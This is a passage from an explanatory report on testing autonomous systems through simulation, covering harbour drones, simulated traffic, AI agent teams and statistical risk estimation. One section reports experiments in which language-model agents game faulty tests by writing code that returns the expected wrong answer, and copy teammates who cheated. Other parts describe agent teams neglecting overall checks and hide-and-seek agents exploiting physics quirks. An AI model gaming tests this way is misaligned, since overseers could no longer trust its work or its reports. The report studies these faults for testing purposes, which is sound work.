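The harbour team could measure the number of failed rounds, the average spacing between drones and the time until the last landing. Suppose all four drones land safely, but only after following each other around the crane for eight minutes. A search for crashes would give this run a low score, while novelty search would keep it and try variations. Quality-diversity search also collects varied runs, but it still needs a score to pick the best run in each cell.

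Jung and colleagues' tool uses much the same principle, since it follows up new patterns of influence, and their results on the first algorithm support that principle. According to Zhou and colleagues, the newer tool found more distinct flaws, 24 against 20, but missed all three in which the swarm stalled or slowed down. Its score depended mostly on the distance to obstacles, so it drove drones into them before they had time to stall. A team looking for unknown behaviour should probably divide its runs between the two kinds of search. Novelty search can pick up random noise, because noise looks new, and somebody has to inspect what it collects.

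### Simulated road traffic

For cars, the other systems include human drivers, cyclists and traffic lights. OmniCAV, a partly government-funded British project described by Moylan, set out to simulate all of them on a three-dimensional model of a 32-kilometre loop of Oxfordshire roads. Ordnance Survey, the national mapping agency, built the model from laser scans and other sources, and the county council supplied data on the traffic lights. One simulator moves the general traffic, and another handles close encounters with the car under test. That car runs as much of its maker's real software and hardware as possible, with simulated sensors.

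Simulating the wide surroundings matters because Moylan expects most unforeseen behaviour to come from interactions between the system and those surroundings. The plan was to have a proof of concept by 2021 and compare its results with track and road tests. The paper therefore provides evidence about how to build such a simulator, but little evidence about how many faults it would find.

The design is also limited to one maker's software in simulated traffic, so it can show how that maker's car affects modelled human drivers but not how it interacts with a rival's automated car. Testing that interaction would require both makers to run their software in the same simulation, and they may be reluctant to share it. A regulator could host the test and keep each maker's code confidential.

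### Cheating that spreads between AI agents

AI agents are programs that use language models to carry out tasks with little supervision. Groups of them are easier to simulate faithfully than groups of drones, because the simulation can run the real software and does not have to model physics. Only the tasks and surroundings are artificial.

Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round, in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026). The agents received programming tasks in which one test was faulty, so no correct program could pass every test. They were told not to work around tests and were allowed to stop and report the problem. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for instance by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

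When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams that shared a record of earlier work, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted, rather than to the agents working in a group. When lone agents were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, and when it was left out of the team instructions, only 4 of 68 team agents did. Testers comparing single systems with groups should give both exactly the same instructions, because a difference like this can easily spoil the comparison.

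The agents then imitated each other. Of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. Vaid then planted the same cheat in many records and changed only the label. Agents copied it most often when it was marked as accepted, but rejecting it gave limited protection. After an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat, 59 of 172 agents that saw one still cheated. A warning in the team chat helped much more if it came before the cheat was marked as accepted; when it came afterwards, 82 per cent of agents still cheated.

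Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the previous work of six neighbours. In each network, one planted agent cheated in every round and 64 planted agents were honest. On the first problem, when the honest agents posted no warnings, the share of cheaters among the remaining 191 rose from 11 to 30 per cent in three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for the others.

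A single cheater probably didn't cause the whole rise. In the first round, at most six agents per network could have seen the planted cheat, but 11 per cent is about 21 agents. Many of them probably cheated for another reason, such as seeing honest neighbours fail, which raised cheating from 0 to 14 per cent in a separate experiment. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

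The result also depends on the model. Fourteen of the experiments used one OpenAI model, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Even so, the result is strong evidence that testing agents individually can miss a serious fault, because the same model behaved so differently once it saw a teammate's work.

### Why teams of agents check less

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers in *Aligning AI Teams*. In one task, the agents had to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No software could meet both targets on the researchers' test data, where catching 95 per cent of cases costs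 at least $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to choose between safety and savings.

Teams running Anthropic's Mythos Preview had a catch rate 59 percentage points lower than a single agent's, missing about 16 more patients out of 28. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, but five or less for two weaker models. But more capable models did not always have larger gaps. When the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. Testing a single agent, or the team on another task, would not have predicted these results.

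The researchers attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Each programmer stayed within its own module, so teams less often than single agents ran the whole program, noticed that it would miss patients and fixed it. Controlling statistically for these three behaviours shrank the gap by 84 per cent. That figure should be treated with some caution, because an AI model judged the behaviours from transcripts after learning each run's outcome. On the news task, the same explanation held consistently for only one model.

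Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The best remedy was a written safety specification together with one agent responsible for the whole program and authorized to change any part of it. All five models came from Anthropic, so other developers' agents may respond differently.

### Separate agents for separate users

The agents in those teams shared a goal. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that each serve a different person but draw on the same resource. It compared teams of these agents with one coordinating agent that serves everybody, in 77 scenarios across four settings: a computing budget, a queue for merging code, a clinic's calendar, and group orders and bookings.

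In the computing budget setting, a coordinator running Claude Opus 5 achieved 64 per cent of the best possible value. Separate agents achieved 30 per cent when they could message each other and 7 per cent when they couldn't. The teams also did worse than the coordinator in the other three settings, though the gap was smaller for the code queue, where they achieved 81 per cent and the coordinator 92. At the clinic, though, Opus 5 agents did better without direct messages, since they could still read shared notes.

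The group orders show that message delay can cause trouble even between programs on the same network. One user made a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. In 94 to 99 per cent of completed orders and bookings, somebody had sent the request to the agent that finalised them, but it reached that agent's working context before the agent acted in only 47 to 67 per cent. When the researchers reran failed cases with Opus 5, 46 per cent succeeded without any change. Blocking the checkout until the agent had read its messages raised this to 73 per cent.

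Larger teams also had more idle agents. As teams with the computing budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the share that ever acted fell from 82 to 25 per cent for GPT-5.6-sol, and from 66 to 10 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5. With GPT-5.6-sol, twelve extra agents raised the number of active agents only from about three to four. Adding an agent to lead the team raised the score at every size, but the largest teams still did not match the coordinator. Each team size was tested on different scenarios, so harder scenarios may explain some of the decline.

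### From small groups to large ones

Small tests are good at finding faults that depend on the order of a few events. Two drones are enough to show that claims can cross, and adding fourteen more does not create a new kind of crossing. Team size alone sometimes makes little difference. When Vaid gave agents an empty record, none of 155 cheated in teams of 7, and 2 of 159 did in teams of 256.

Small tests poorly predict anything that accumulates or uses up a shared capacity, such as waiting time, radio traffic or unread messages. The harbour team could check this by running two, four and eight drones, predicting the result for sixteen, and then running sixteen. With a two-second message delay, a straight line through the results for four and eight drones predicts about 44 failed rounds for sixteen, but the true average is 156.

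Full-size runs can be expensive. Paliskara and colleagues report that running 74 of their scenarios once, with Opus 5 agents that could message each other, took about 3.4 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. A team with a limited budget can do most of its runs with small groups but should keep some for the largest group it expects to field. For those large runs, it can choose the conditions in which results got worse fastest as the group grew, since a straight-line prediction is most likely to be wrong there.

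## Recognising and explaining behaviour nobody specified

When two harbour drones repeatedly claim the landing pad and withdraw, a script that checks for collisions will pass the run, because every drone is flying steadily and keeping its distance. Another check, or a person, has to detect that no drone has landed.

This is the oracle problem. A test oracle is the rule or person that judges a run. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, calls an oracle sound if everything it accepts is acceptable, and complete if it accepts everything that is acceptable. The collision check is complete, since no acceptable run contains a collision, but it isn't sound, because it accepts the standoff. Oracles generally can't be both sound and complete. *The Role of Road Features and Vehicle Dynamics in Cost-Effective Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) still describes the problem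 as open, and notes that many simulated driving tests decide between pass and fail by whether the car went out of bounds.

### Checks that need no detailed specification

Some behaviour, such as a crash or a deadlock, is wrong in almost any system. Testers can turn their expectations into invariants, which are rules that should hold in every run. For the harbour, one rule might be that the pad never stays empty for more than a minute while a drone is waiting, which would catch the standoff. Another might be that no object speeds up without an outside force, which would catch errors in the simulator. Invariants take little enough computation to check in every run, but they miss any harm that nobody has written a rule against. For example, drones that learn to save charge by hovering low over a fish market may not break any of the rules.

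With metamorphic testing, the tester doesn't need to know the right answer for any single run. The tester changes the input in a way that should have a known effect on the output, then checks for that effect. Renumbering the four drones, for instance, should not affect how long the landings take. If the software always lets the lowest number go first, renumbering will change which drone runs short of charge, and comparing the runs will reveal this even if nobody knows the best landing order. Another such test is to remove a pedestrian from a camera image and check whether a car's planned path changes.

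Some relations predict only the direction of a change. More charge should never make a safe landing less likely, and more time should not make a mission harder. Mullins's underwater vehicle broke the second relation when a longer time window led it to waste fuel at a barrier. But metamorphic tests miss faults that affect both runs equally. The standoff occurs whichever numbers the drones have, so renumbering them won't reveal it. A relation can also be wrong. For example, mirroring the harbour left to right should mirror the flight paths, unless the drones carry their cameras on one side.

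### Comparing runs with one another

The comparison of ACAS X with TCAS under the same disturbances was an example of differential testing. If an earlier version of the software has served well for a year, it makes a useful oracle, because its behaviour reflects many expectations that nobody wrote down. But any fault that both versions share will go unnoticed, and an intended improvement will show up as a difference too. The team should first compare the old version with itself. If identical runs differ by ten seconds in landing time, a ten-second difference between versions is little evidence that the new version behaves differently.

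Outlier detection needs no second version. The team describes each run by a few measurements, such as landing time and charge used, and looks at the runs furthest from the rest. This can miss bad behaviour that is common. If the drones waste two minutes in every run, no run stands out. A rule that picks the strangest 1 per cent will also flag 1,000 of 100,000 runs even when nothing is wrong.

Analysts can also make the opposite mistake. In *Stability and Sensitivity Measures for Solutions*, Tolk (2016) warns that they often discard rare but plausible results because these don't fit the expected bell curve. Autonomous systems make choices, so small random differences can lead to distinct outcomes. In Tolk's example, the results of 30 runs under identical conditions gathered around two values, about 11 and 35, so an average would describe neither group. Tolk recommends cluster analysis, which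 the Range Adversarial Planning Tool also uses. A small cluster may be a second kind of behaviour that deserves its own explanation.

### Measuring emergence

A team can also measure interaction directly. Porter, McAnally and colleagues (2020), in *Trustworthy Autonomy*, a study by the Institute for Defense Analyses, recommend judging emergence by the size of its impact instead of asking whether it is present. That suggests a simple measure:

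interaction effect = result of the group − result predicted from its members alone

If one drone takes 40 seconds to land and clear the pad, four drones landing in turn should take 160 seconds. If they take 400, interaction between the drones has added 240 seconds. This difference is easy to explain, but it is only as accurate as the predicted time, and it misses effects that leave the total unchanged, such as one drone always having to land last.

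Mutual information, a more general measure from information theory, is how much knowing one drone's state reduces uncertainty about another's. Suppose each drone holds a claim on the pad half the time. If the two act independently, the mutual information is 0 bits, and if they always claim at the same moments, it is 1 bit. It is also 1 bit if they take perfect turns, with one claiming exactly when the other doesn't. The measure would therefore be equally high for the standoff and for ideal cooperation, and somebody would still have to look at the runs to tell them apart.

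### Review by people and language models

People can notice things that no check covers, but they can't watch many runs. If an odd behaviour occurs in one run in 100, a random sample of 200 runs has an 87 per cent chance of including it. If it occurs in one run in 1,000, the chance is only 18 per cent. Reviewers may also see a behaviour without recognising that it is odd. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) warns that experts' verdicts on driving tests depend heavily on their experience and may be unreliable or subjective. A team can have two people judge the same runs separately, and include a few runs with known oddities to see how many they catch.

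Language models can read far more logs than people can, and they can describe problems that no rule was written to detect. The evidence from 2026 supports using them to suggest explanations more than relying on their verdicts. In *Bug2Scenario*, Cao, Mao and colleagues (2026) asked language models to explain failures of driving software, then used the explanations to generate new scenarios that should fail for the same reason. They treated each explanation as a hypothesis, and people made the final judgement from the simulator's records. The share of scenarios that clearly kept the original cause was 6.7 percentage points higher than without this guidance, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.104). With borderline cases included, the difference was 10.6 points (p = 0.011). These figures measure the generated scenarios, so they don't show how often a model errs when reviewing runs.

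A reviewer's error rate also depends on the system and on how rare the problem is, so the team has to measure it on its own runs. Suppose a model catches 90 per cent of odd runs and wrongly flags 5 per cent of ordinary ones. If 10 of 10,000 runs are odd, it will flag 9 of them along with about 500 ordinary runs, so fewer than one flag in 50 will be correct. This may still be useful, because people then watch about 500 runs instead of 10,000. To estimate how many odd runs the model misses, the team needs to watch a sample of the runs it cleared. The team should also hide each run's outcome from the model when asking it about a suspected cause, which Srinivasan and colleagues did not do.

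### From a strange run to its cause

The first step with a strange run is to replay it, using the exact software version, settings, random seeds and, ideally, the arrival time of every message. Even then, the behaviour may not recur. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) found that the CARLA simulator gave significantly different results in tests with the same starting conditions and events. Work cited in *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026) found that up to 74 per cent of driving tests were unstable in some set-ups. One replay without the behaviour is therefore a poor reason to drop a finding. If a failure recurs in one replay out of ten, the team needs 29 replays for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it again.

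Next, the team reduces the run to the fewest conditions that still produce the behaviour. With 20 factors, it can return each one to its ordinary value in turn and keep the change if the behaviour persists. That takes 20 runs if the behaviour recurs reliably. For a log with thousands of events, delta debugging is faster. *Finding Failure Causes through Automated Testing* describes the algorithm, which splits the log into parts and tries each part alone. If none reproduces the failure, it tries leaving out one part at a time, and if that doesn't work either, it cuts the log into smaller parts. If one event out of 1,024 is responsible, halving the log finds it in at most 20 runs.

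Valle and colleagues adapted the method to failures that occur only on some runs, by repeating each test and comparing the results statistically. They tried it on a lift-dispatching system, a small rover and a robot arm. The shortened tests often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals, probably because they left out events that added randomness. However, ten reductions of the same rover failure gave routes of ten different lengths. A reduced case is one small set of conditions that produces the failure, and there may be others.

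The team then runs the reduced case in a more accurate simulator. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, counted a failure of lane-keeping software as valid if it recurred in other simulators. Only 47 per cent of the failures they found with a single simulator were valid, compared with 70 per cent when the search used two together. Agreement between simulators is good evidence that a failure is not a quirk of one program, but two simulators can share a wrong assumption.

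A fast simulator can also miss failures. *SimFusion* (2026), by Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, includes a scenario in which another car cuts in front. Six searches of it in a fast simulator produced no failure that an accurate simulator confirmed, while six searches in the accurate simulator found an average of 129 failures each. In a pedestrian scenario, the researchers reran a sample of cases that had passed in the fast simulator, and 20 per cent failed in the accurate one. This is a strong reason to reserve some accurate runs for conditions that appear settled.

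The team must next trace the cause, because a reduced case shows only the conditions under which the behaviour occurs. In the standoff, the conditions are delayed messages and nearly simultaneous arrivals, and the cause is that both drones wait exactly ten seconds. The team can test this explanation by changing one drone's wait to 11 seconds. That drone should then receive the other's new claim before making its own, and the standoff should end. If it doesn't, the explanation is wrong or incomplete.

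### Hide-and-seek and the physics engine

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable boxes and ramps. The hiders scored points when all of them were out of sight, and the seekers scored when they could see at least one hider. The agents received no reward for using objects. After about 25 million games, the hiders began building shelters from boxes. The seekers later learned to climb in with ramps, and the hiders responded by locking the ramps at the edge of the play area.

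The researchers expected this to be the last stage. But after 380 million games in all, the seekers were using a locked ramp to climb onto a box and then "surfing" the box to the shelter. The hiders learned to lock every box first. Somebody who hadn't watched the games would not have been able to work this out from the score or simple statistics. The hiders' score kept falling even after they had found a defence, and surfing only slightly increased box movement.

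Surfing worked because the simulator let agents push themselves along whether or not they were touching the ground, so an agent standing on a box could hold it and drag it along. The physics engine was correctly applying a rule that the researchers had chosen. According to Packt Hub, hiders exploited the way the engine handled contact between objects to push ramps out of the play area. In early versions that had no penalty for leaving the play area, some hiders picked up a box and kept running.

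Testers can separate these explanations by changing one part of the simulation at a time. Calculating the physics in smaller time steps would probably change the vanishing-ramp trick, because errors in contact physics usually depend on the step size. Surfing would continue with smaller steps, or with a different physics engine that used the same movement rule, but it should stop once agents can push only against the ground. Running away would continue after all these changes because it comes from a gap in the scoring, and a real robot scored the same way could do it too.

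Whether a behaviour is an artefact also depends on the machine. A wheeled robot standing on a box can't drag the box along, because its wheels push against the box itself. A drone gripping a box could move it, because the drone pushes against the air. The harbour team therefore has to check what its own drones could do before dismissing a behaviour that looks absurd. If it finds an artefact and corrects the simulator, it also has to retrain any component that learned in the uncorrected version, since the component may have come to rely on the error.

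### An invented example of triage

Suppose the harbour team completes 100,000 runs (the numbers are invented). Its checks flag 120 runs with collisions, 1,900 in which the pad stood empty too long, 260 whose result changed when the drones were renumbered, and the 1,000 runs with the most unusual measurements. Many runs appear on more than one list, so the checks flag 2,700 different runs in total. Reviewers also watch 200 unflagged runs and pick out two in which the drones queue behind the moored ship, out of the wind.

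| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Runs completed | 100,000 |
| Runs picked out by a check or a reviewer | 2,702 |
| Groups of runs with similar events | 40 |
| Groups that recur on replay | 34 |
| Different cases after reduction | 14 |
| Cases that recur in the accurate simulator | 9 |
| Apparent causes | 6 |

The team keeps a list of the six groups that did not recur and checks whether later runs resemble them. Of the five cases that disappeared in the accurate simulator, it traces four to errors in the fast simulator, such as wind that changed direction instantly behind the ship. It can't explain the fifth, so that case stays open.

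The number of runs in a group is a poor guide to its importance. The 1,900 standoffs seem to share one cause, the identical waits, while three collisions come from a camera that misidentifies netting as the pad. Runs in the same group can also have different causes. When the team gives the drones random waits and reruns all 1,900 standoffs, 60 still stall. In these, a drone claimed the pad and then lost its radio link, so the others kept waiting for it. A random sample of three standoffs would have had only about a 9 per cent chance of including one of these, so the team would probably have missed this seventh cause without the full rerun.

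Cao and colleagues give an example of why labels are unreliable. In one case, a car collided with another road user whose path crossed its own. When they asked for similar scenarios using only the failure's label, they got a car running a red light. When they used the explanation of the crash instead, they got a scenario that reproduced the conflict between the two paths.

### Severity, repairs and useful surprises

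To judge severity, the team considers the worst plausible harm, how often the reduced conditions occur on the real quay, and whether the operator could step in. A 40-second standoff may be tolerable with full batteries but dangerous with nearly empty ones.

After a repair, the team reruns the old failures with small changes to the weather, timing and positions, since an identical run may pass only because the repair shifted an event by half a second. The team should also rerun a sample of successes, because random waits could delay a drone that used to land with little charge to spare. The team then adds each confirmed failure to a permanent set of tests for later versions.

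Some unplanned behaviour is worth keeping. Queuing behind the ship might save charge, but the team should check this as carefully as it would a fault, because simulators often model sheltered air badly. If the benefit is real, the team needs to make the behaviour a written requirement, test its limits and tell operators to expect it. Otherwise the next update may remove it, or an operator may mistake it for a malfunction and intervene. Porter and colleagues consider useful surprises rare and think that looking for them wastes test resources. That seems right for a team with a safety deadline, but keeping one that turns up anyway takes little effort.

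The developers can explain what a behaviour does, but they shouldn't be the only ones to decide whether it is acceptable. For the harbour, that decision belongs to whoever is responsible for safety on the quay, with advice from the operators. Responsibility is harder to assign when a behaviour arises between systems with different owners. Porter and colleagues describe a case in which an Air Force system causes trouble in an Army one, and each service would want the other to make the repair. Under current practice, the newer system has to be changed, although changing the older one may be easier. They recommend that the Department of Defense decide who is responsible for repairs and consider a central organisation to test for such interactions.

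## What the results say about risk, and when to stop

Once the harbour team has repaired the faults it found, it may want to claim that it looked hard for failures and that failures are now rare. Its covering arrays, searches and reviewers support the first claim but do little to support the second. To show that failures are rare, the team needs runs drawn at random, with each condition as common as it is on the quay.

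### The rule of three

If the drones fail in a fraction p of missions, the chance that n independent runs all succeed is (1 − p)^n. For large n, that chance drops to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. This gives the rule of three: after n runs without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about

3 / n

After 300,000 runs without a failure, which 1,000 machines could finish in two and a half hours, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1 in 100,000. If the true rate were higher, the team would have had at least a 95 per cent chance of seeing a failure. One failure in n runs raises the bound to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to 6.3/n.

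Whether a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 missions is low enough depends on how much the drones fly. At ten missions a day, one harbour would have a failure about every 27 years, while a company with 1,000 such harbours would have one about every ten days.

Requiring zero failures also rejects some good systems. If the true failure rate is one in a million, ten times better than required, 300,000 runs still have a 26 per cent chance of including at least one failure. The team could instead decide beforehand to do 475,000 runs and accept up to one failure. This gives the same bound, and a system with a one-in-a-million failure rate would pass 92 per cent of the time.

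The rule's assumptions are easy to break without noticing. Running 3,000 sets of conditions 100 times each does not give 300,000 independent runs. If the automatic checks catch only half of all failures, the bound doubles. The count goes back to zero after a repair, since the earlier runs tested different software. The bound applies only to the simulator, so it does not cover failures the simulator cannot produce.

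### When nobody knows how common the conditions are

The hardest requirement is to sample conditions as often as they occur in use. In *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, a paper for the Institute for Defense Analyses, Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018) argue that statistical sampling cannot solve the problem, since testers will probably not know how often an autonomous system meets each condition. They say this holds even without an enemy, because the possible combinations of machine state, surroundings, mission and training data are too numerous to sample representatively, and small changes in input can cause large changes in behaviour. If a system keeps learning in service, testers may be unable to predict even which states it can reach. The paper exempts simple systems such as anti-lock brakes.

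Instead of sampling, Sparrow and colleagues recommend searching for problem areas, recording how the machine perceives and reasons, and combining all the evidence into an argument that the system is dependable. They note that the US military already fields explosives this way. Analysts put the chance of a catastrophic failure below one in a million or one in ten million, although nobody could run enough tests to confirm such a low probability.

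Part of this argument is easy to answer. Testers need a distribution only for the system's starting state and for what reaches it from outside, because the real software produces the later internal states as it runs. Some of these inputs can be measured, such as the wind on the quay or the gaps between arrivals.

A team can also bound the failure rate when the simulated distribution is wrong, provided it can limit how wrong the distribution is. Suppose the pad was icy in 1 per cent of the 300,000 clean runs but is icy in 20 per cent of real missions. In the worst case, every failure happens on ice. The 3,000 icy runs bound the failure rate on ice at 1 in 1,000, so the overall bound is 1 in 5,000 instead of 1 in 100,000. This 20-fold increase is the ratio of the real frequency of ice to the simulated one. With several conditions, the largest such ratio gives the worst case. If a condition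 never appeared in the runs, the ratio is infinite and the runs give no bound.

The argument is much stronger for enemies, new missions and systems that keep learning. An enemy who discovers that late messages stall the drones will delay messages every time, so past radio records can't predict how often messages will be late. Searching for the worst case works better in these cases. But the example of explosives doesn't transfer easily. Engineers can often calculate a very low failure rate for a weapon from separate safety devices whose physics they understand, and there is no comparable calculation for a learned camera system.

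### Importance sampling

Even with a known distribution, random runs are a slow way to measure rare failures. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, note that if near collisions have a probability of one in a billion, a reliable estimate takes billions of simulated encounters. Importance sampling reduces the number by running dangerous conditions more often than they really occur, then giving each failure less weight to compensate:

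estimated failure rate = (1/n) × Σ I(x_i) × P(x_i) / q(x_i)

Here x_i stands for the conditions in run i, and I(x_i) is 1 if the run failed and 0 if it didn't. P(x_i) is the probability of those conditions in reality, and q(x_i) is their probability in the campaign.

In the harbour, suppose one mission in 1,000 meets a sudden storm, and the drones fail in 2 per cent of storms and never otherwise. The true failure rate is 2 in 100,000. In 10,000 ordinary runs, the team would expect 0.2 failures, so it would probably see none. If it puts a storm in half of the 10,000 runs, it should see about 100 failures. Each has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimate is

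100 × 0.002 / 10,000 = 0.00002

This is the right answer, with a standard error of about 10 per cent. Ordinary sampling would need five million runs to be as precise.

The estimate is correct on average only if q is above zero wherever a failure is possible. In practice, q also has to be large enough there for failures to appear in the runs. Suppose the drones also fail in one calm mission in 100,000, for a reason nobody suspects. The true rate is then 3 in 100,000, but the 5,000 calm runs have only a 5 per cent chance of including such a failure. The team will usually report 2 in 100,000 with a small error. By the rule of three, 5,000 calm runs without a failure rule out only rates above about 60 in 100,000. Importance sampling measures suspected dangers efficiently, but the team still needs many ordinary runs to put an upper limit on the rate of unsuspected ones.

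### How aviation estimates collision risk

Aviation has decades of radar recordings from which to measure how aircraft come close to each other. An encounter model turns these recordings into a probability distribution that a computer can sample. Lincoln Laboratory (2008) built one for US aircraft under air traffic control, and Katz and colleagues explain how such models work:

1. Analysts find close encounters in the radar tracks and extract variables such as altitude, speed and rate of climb.
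2. They fit a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how variables depend on one another. It captures, for instance, that aircraft at higher altitudes tend to fly faster.
3. They fit another network to describe how each moment of flight depends on the one before.
4. To create an encounter, a computer draws a starting situation from the first network and moves it forward with the second.

Engineers then simulate the same encounters with and without a collision-avoidance system, and compare the results:

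risk ratio = probability of a near collision with the system / probability without it

A collision avoidance system can fail to prevent a near collision, or it can cause one by sending an aircraft the wrong way, so engineers also count the two separately. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) compared TCAS with an early ACAS X, using millions of encounters modelled on nine months of US radar data. The risk ratio was 3.60 per cent for TCAS and 1.48 per cent for ACAS X. ACAS X caused half as many near collisions as TCAS, and the number it failed to prevent was two thirds lower.

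European tests found a smaller advantage for a later version, ACAS Xa. EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) describes an encounter model based on more than 12 million flight hours. The analysts removed the effect of recorded TCAS instructions so that simulated aircraft would not start evading each other before the system under test reacted. They then set every pair to pass within 500 feet horizontally, because it is largely chance whether two aircraft on such paths pass that close or somewhat further apart. This concentrated the runs on dangerous encounters, much as importance sampling does, and nine million of them represented about 30 billion flight hours.

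If pilots followed their instructions, the risk ratio was 3.7 to 4.2 per cent for ACAS Xa and about 4.9 per cent for TCAS. But when both aircraft carried a collision-avoidance system and were between 5,000 and 13,500 feet, ACAS Xa did worse than TCAS, with more than 99 per cent confidence. The analysts traced this to encounters in which one aircraft climbs or descends after another and ACAS Xa tells it to level off after crossing the other's altitude. The overall average would have hidden this weakness. The analysts found it because they were looking for any measure on which ACAS Xa was worse, and because 6.6 million of their nine million encounters were in that altitude band with both aircraft equipped. The added risk was tiny, and EUROCONTROL recommended accepting the system. European law now permits its use, according to FlightGlobal's *European legislation clears aircraft to fly with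 ACAS Xa collision-avoidance systems*.

### How far to trust the aviation figures

Thirty billion simulated hours can't contain much more information about real traffic than the 12 million recorded hours behind them. A type of encounter that happens once in four million flight hours has a 5 per cent chance of being absent from the recordings (the rule of three), but it would happen about 7,500 times in 30 billion real hours. The model can recombine recorded features into new encounters, which helps, but it has no data on features missing from the recordings.

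EUROCONTROL had too few recordings of encounters among three or more aircraft to model them, so it relied on US simulations instead. Adaptive stress testing had found conflicting instructions in such encounters, so the ones EUROCONTROL could not model include some of the most interesting failures. This supports Sparrow and colleagues, even in a field with unusually good data.

The human part of the distribution is uncertain too. As in the stress tests of ACAS X, the standard simulated pilot always obeys after a fixed delay. *What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2023), from the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, cites a survey suggesting that pilots do not follow about 11 per cent of instructions. US radar data suggest the figure is 38 per cent for instructions to climb or descend near large airports. In one of the centre's simulations, each pilot had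 a 10 per cent chance of ignoring all instructions, so both pilots did nothing in 1 per cent of encounters that were heading for a near collision. Their inaction mattered far more than the choice between TCAS and ACAS Xa.

Even when pilots obeyed the advisories, varying how quickly and strongly they responded raised the estimated risk by 13 to 30 per cent for TCAS and by 34 to 600 per cent for ACAS Xa in encounters with turns or changes in vertical speed. ACAS Xa still did better in most types of encounter. The study used a development version and did not weight encounters by how common they are, so it doesn't overturn the European result. But it shows that a risk ratio is more reliable for comparing two systems under the same assumptions than for predicting the number of near collisions.

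### Testing cars in hostile traffic

Cars are harder to model because several road users interact at once, over minutes instead of seconds. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, applied importance sampling to this problem. The simulated drivers around the car under test normally behave as real drivers do in recorded data. At selected moments, a neural network sets the probability that one of them makes a dangerous manoeuvre, such as cutting in. If real drivers would do this once in 10,000 such moments and the simulated driver does it once in ten, a crash that follows gets a weight of one thousandth in the crash count. If a run has several such moments, the computer multiplies their weights.

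Ordinary reinforcement learning could not train traffic to cause crashes, because almost every moment of driving is uneventful and gives the network nothing to learn from. Dense reinforcement learning keeps only the critical moments. In one experiment, it discarded 99.3 per cent of the time steps and learned successfully.

On a simulated two-lane highway with natural traffic, 1.6 in every ten million 400-metre test drives ended in a crash. The rate was about 20,000 times higher in the hostile traffic, but the two estimates agreed once the results were weighted to correct for the added hostility. Estimating the crash rate to within 30 per cent took 190 million test drives in natural traffic and about 91,000 in hostile traffic, roughly 2,100 times fewer. For 25-kilometre trips the reduction was about 940-fold. The same hostile traffic also worked for a second driving model without retraining,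 which is useful to a team that updates its software often.

The researchers then tested a real Lincoln sedan among virtual cars on two test tracks. They needed 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, and calculated that testing in natural traffic would have taken more than 20 million on each. The paper's widely quoted speed-up of 100,000 times comes from this comparison. It refers to the number of tests, and was measured on a car running open-source software.

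The result is strong evidence that importance sampling can work in complicated traffic, although the network underestimated the crash rate when the researchers trained it only on traffic it was generating itself. The hostile traffic also varies only the movements of other vehicles and the shape of the road. A crash caused by low sun or a software fault on an empty road would be no more common than in ordinary testing, and 117 tests would almost certainly miss it.

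Later researchers have built on the method. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) uses dense learning to create adaptive test traffic. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) cites it as evidence that learning-based methods can expose failures, and proposes maps of risk around the car as a denser source of guidance.

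### Estimating what the campaign has not yet seen

Failure rates concern outcomes that the team knows how to count. To estimate how much unfamiliar behaviour remains, it can use a method from ecology and codebreaking, the Good–Turing estimate:

chance that the next run shows a new type = types seen exactly once / number of runs

If four types of behaviour have each appeared exactly once in 100,000 runs, the chance that the next run shows a new type is about 4 in 100,000. This is because, if the runs were shuffled, the last one would show a type absent from all the others only if it was one of the four runs that produced those types.

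*STADS* (2018) applies the estimate to fuzzing, where a "type" is a path through the program. In one campaign, only one path per 1.3 million inputs had appeared exactly once. Since a new path may be harmless, the estimate is an upper limit on the chance that the next input reveals a new vulnerability. The estimate is useful even if the campaign has found no vulnerabilities.

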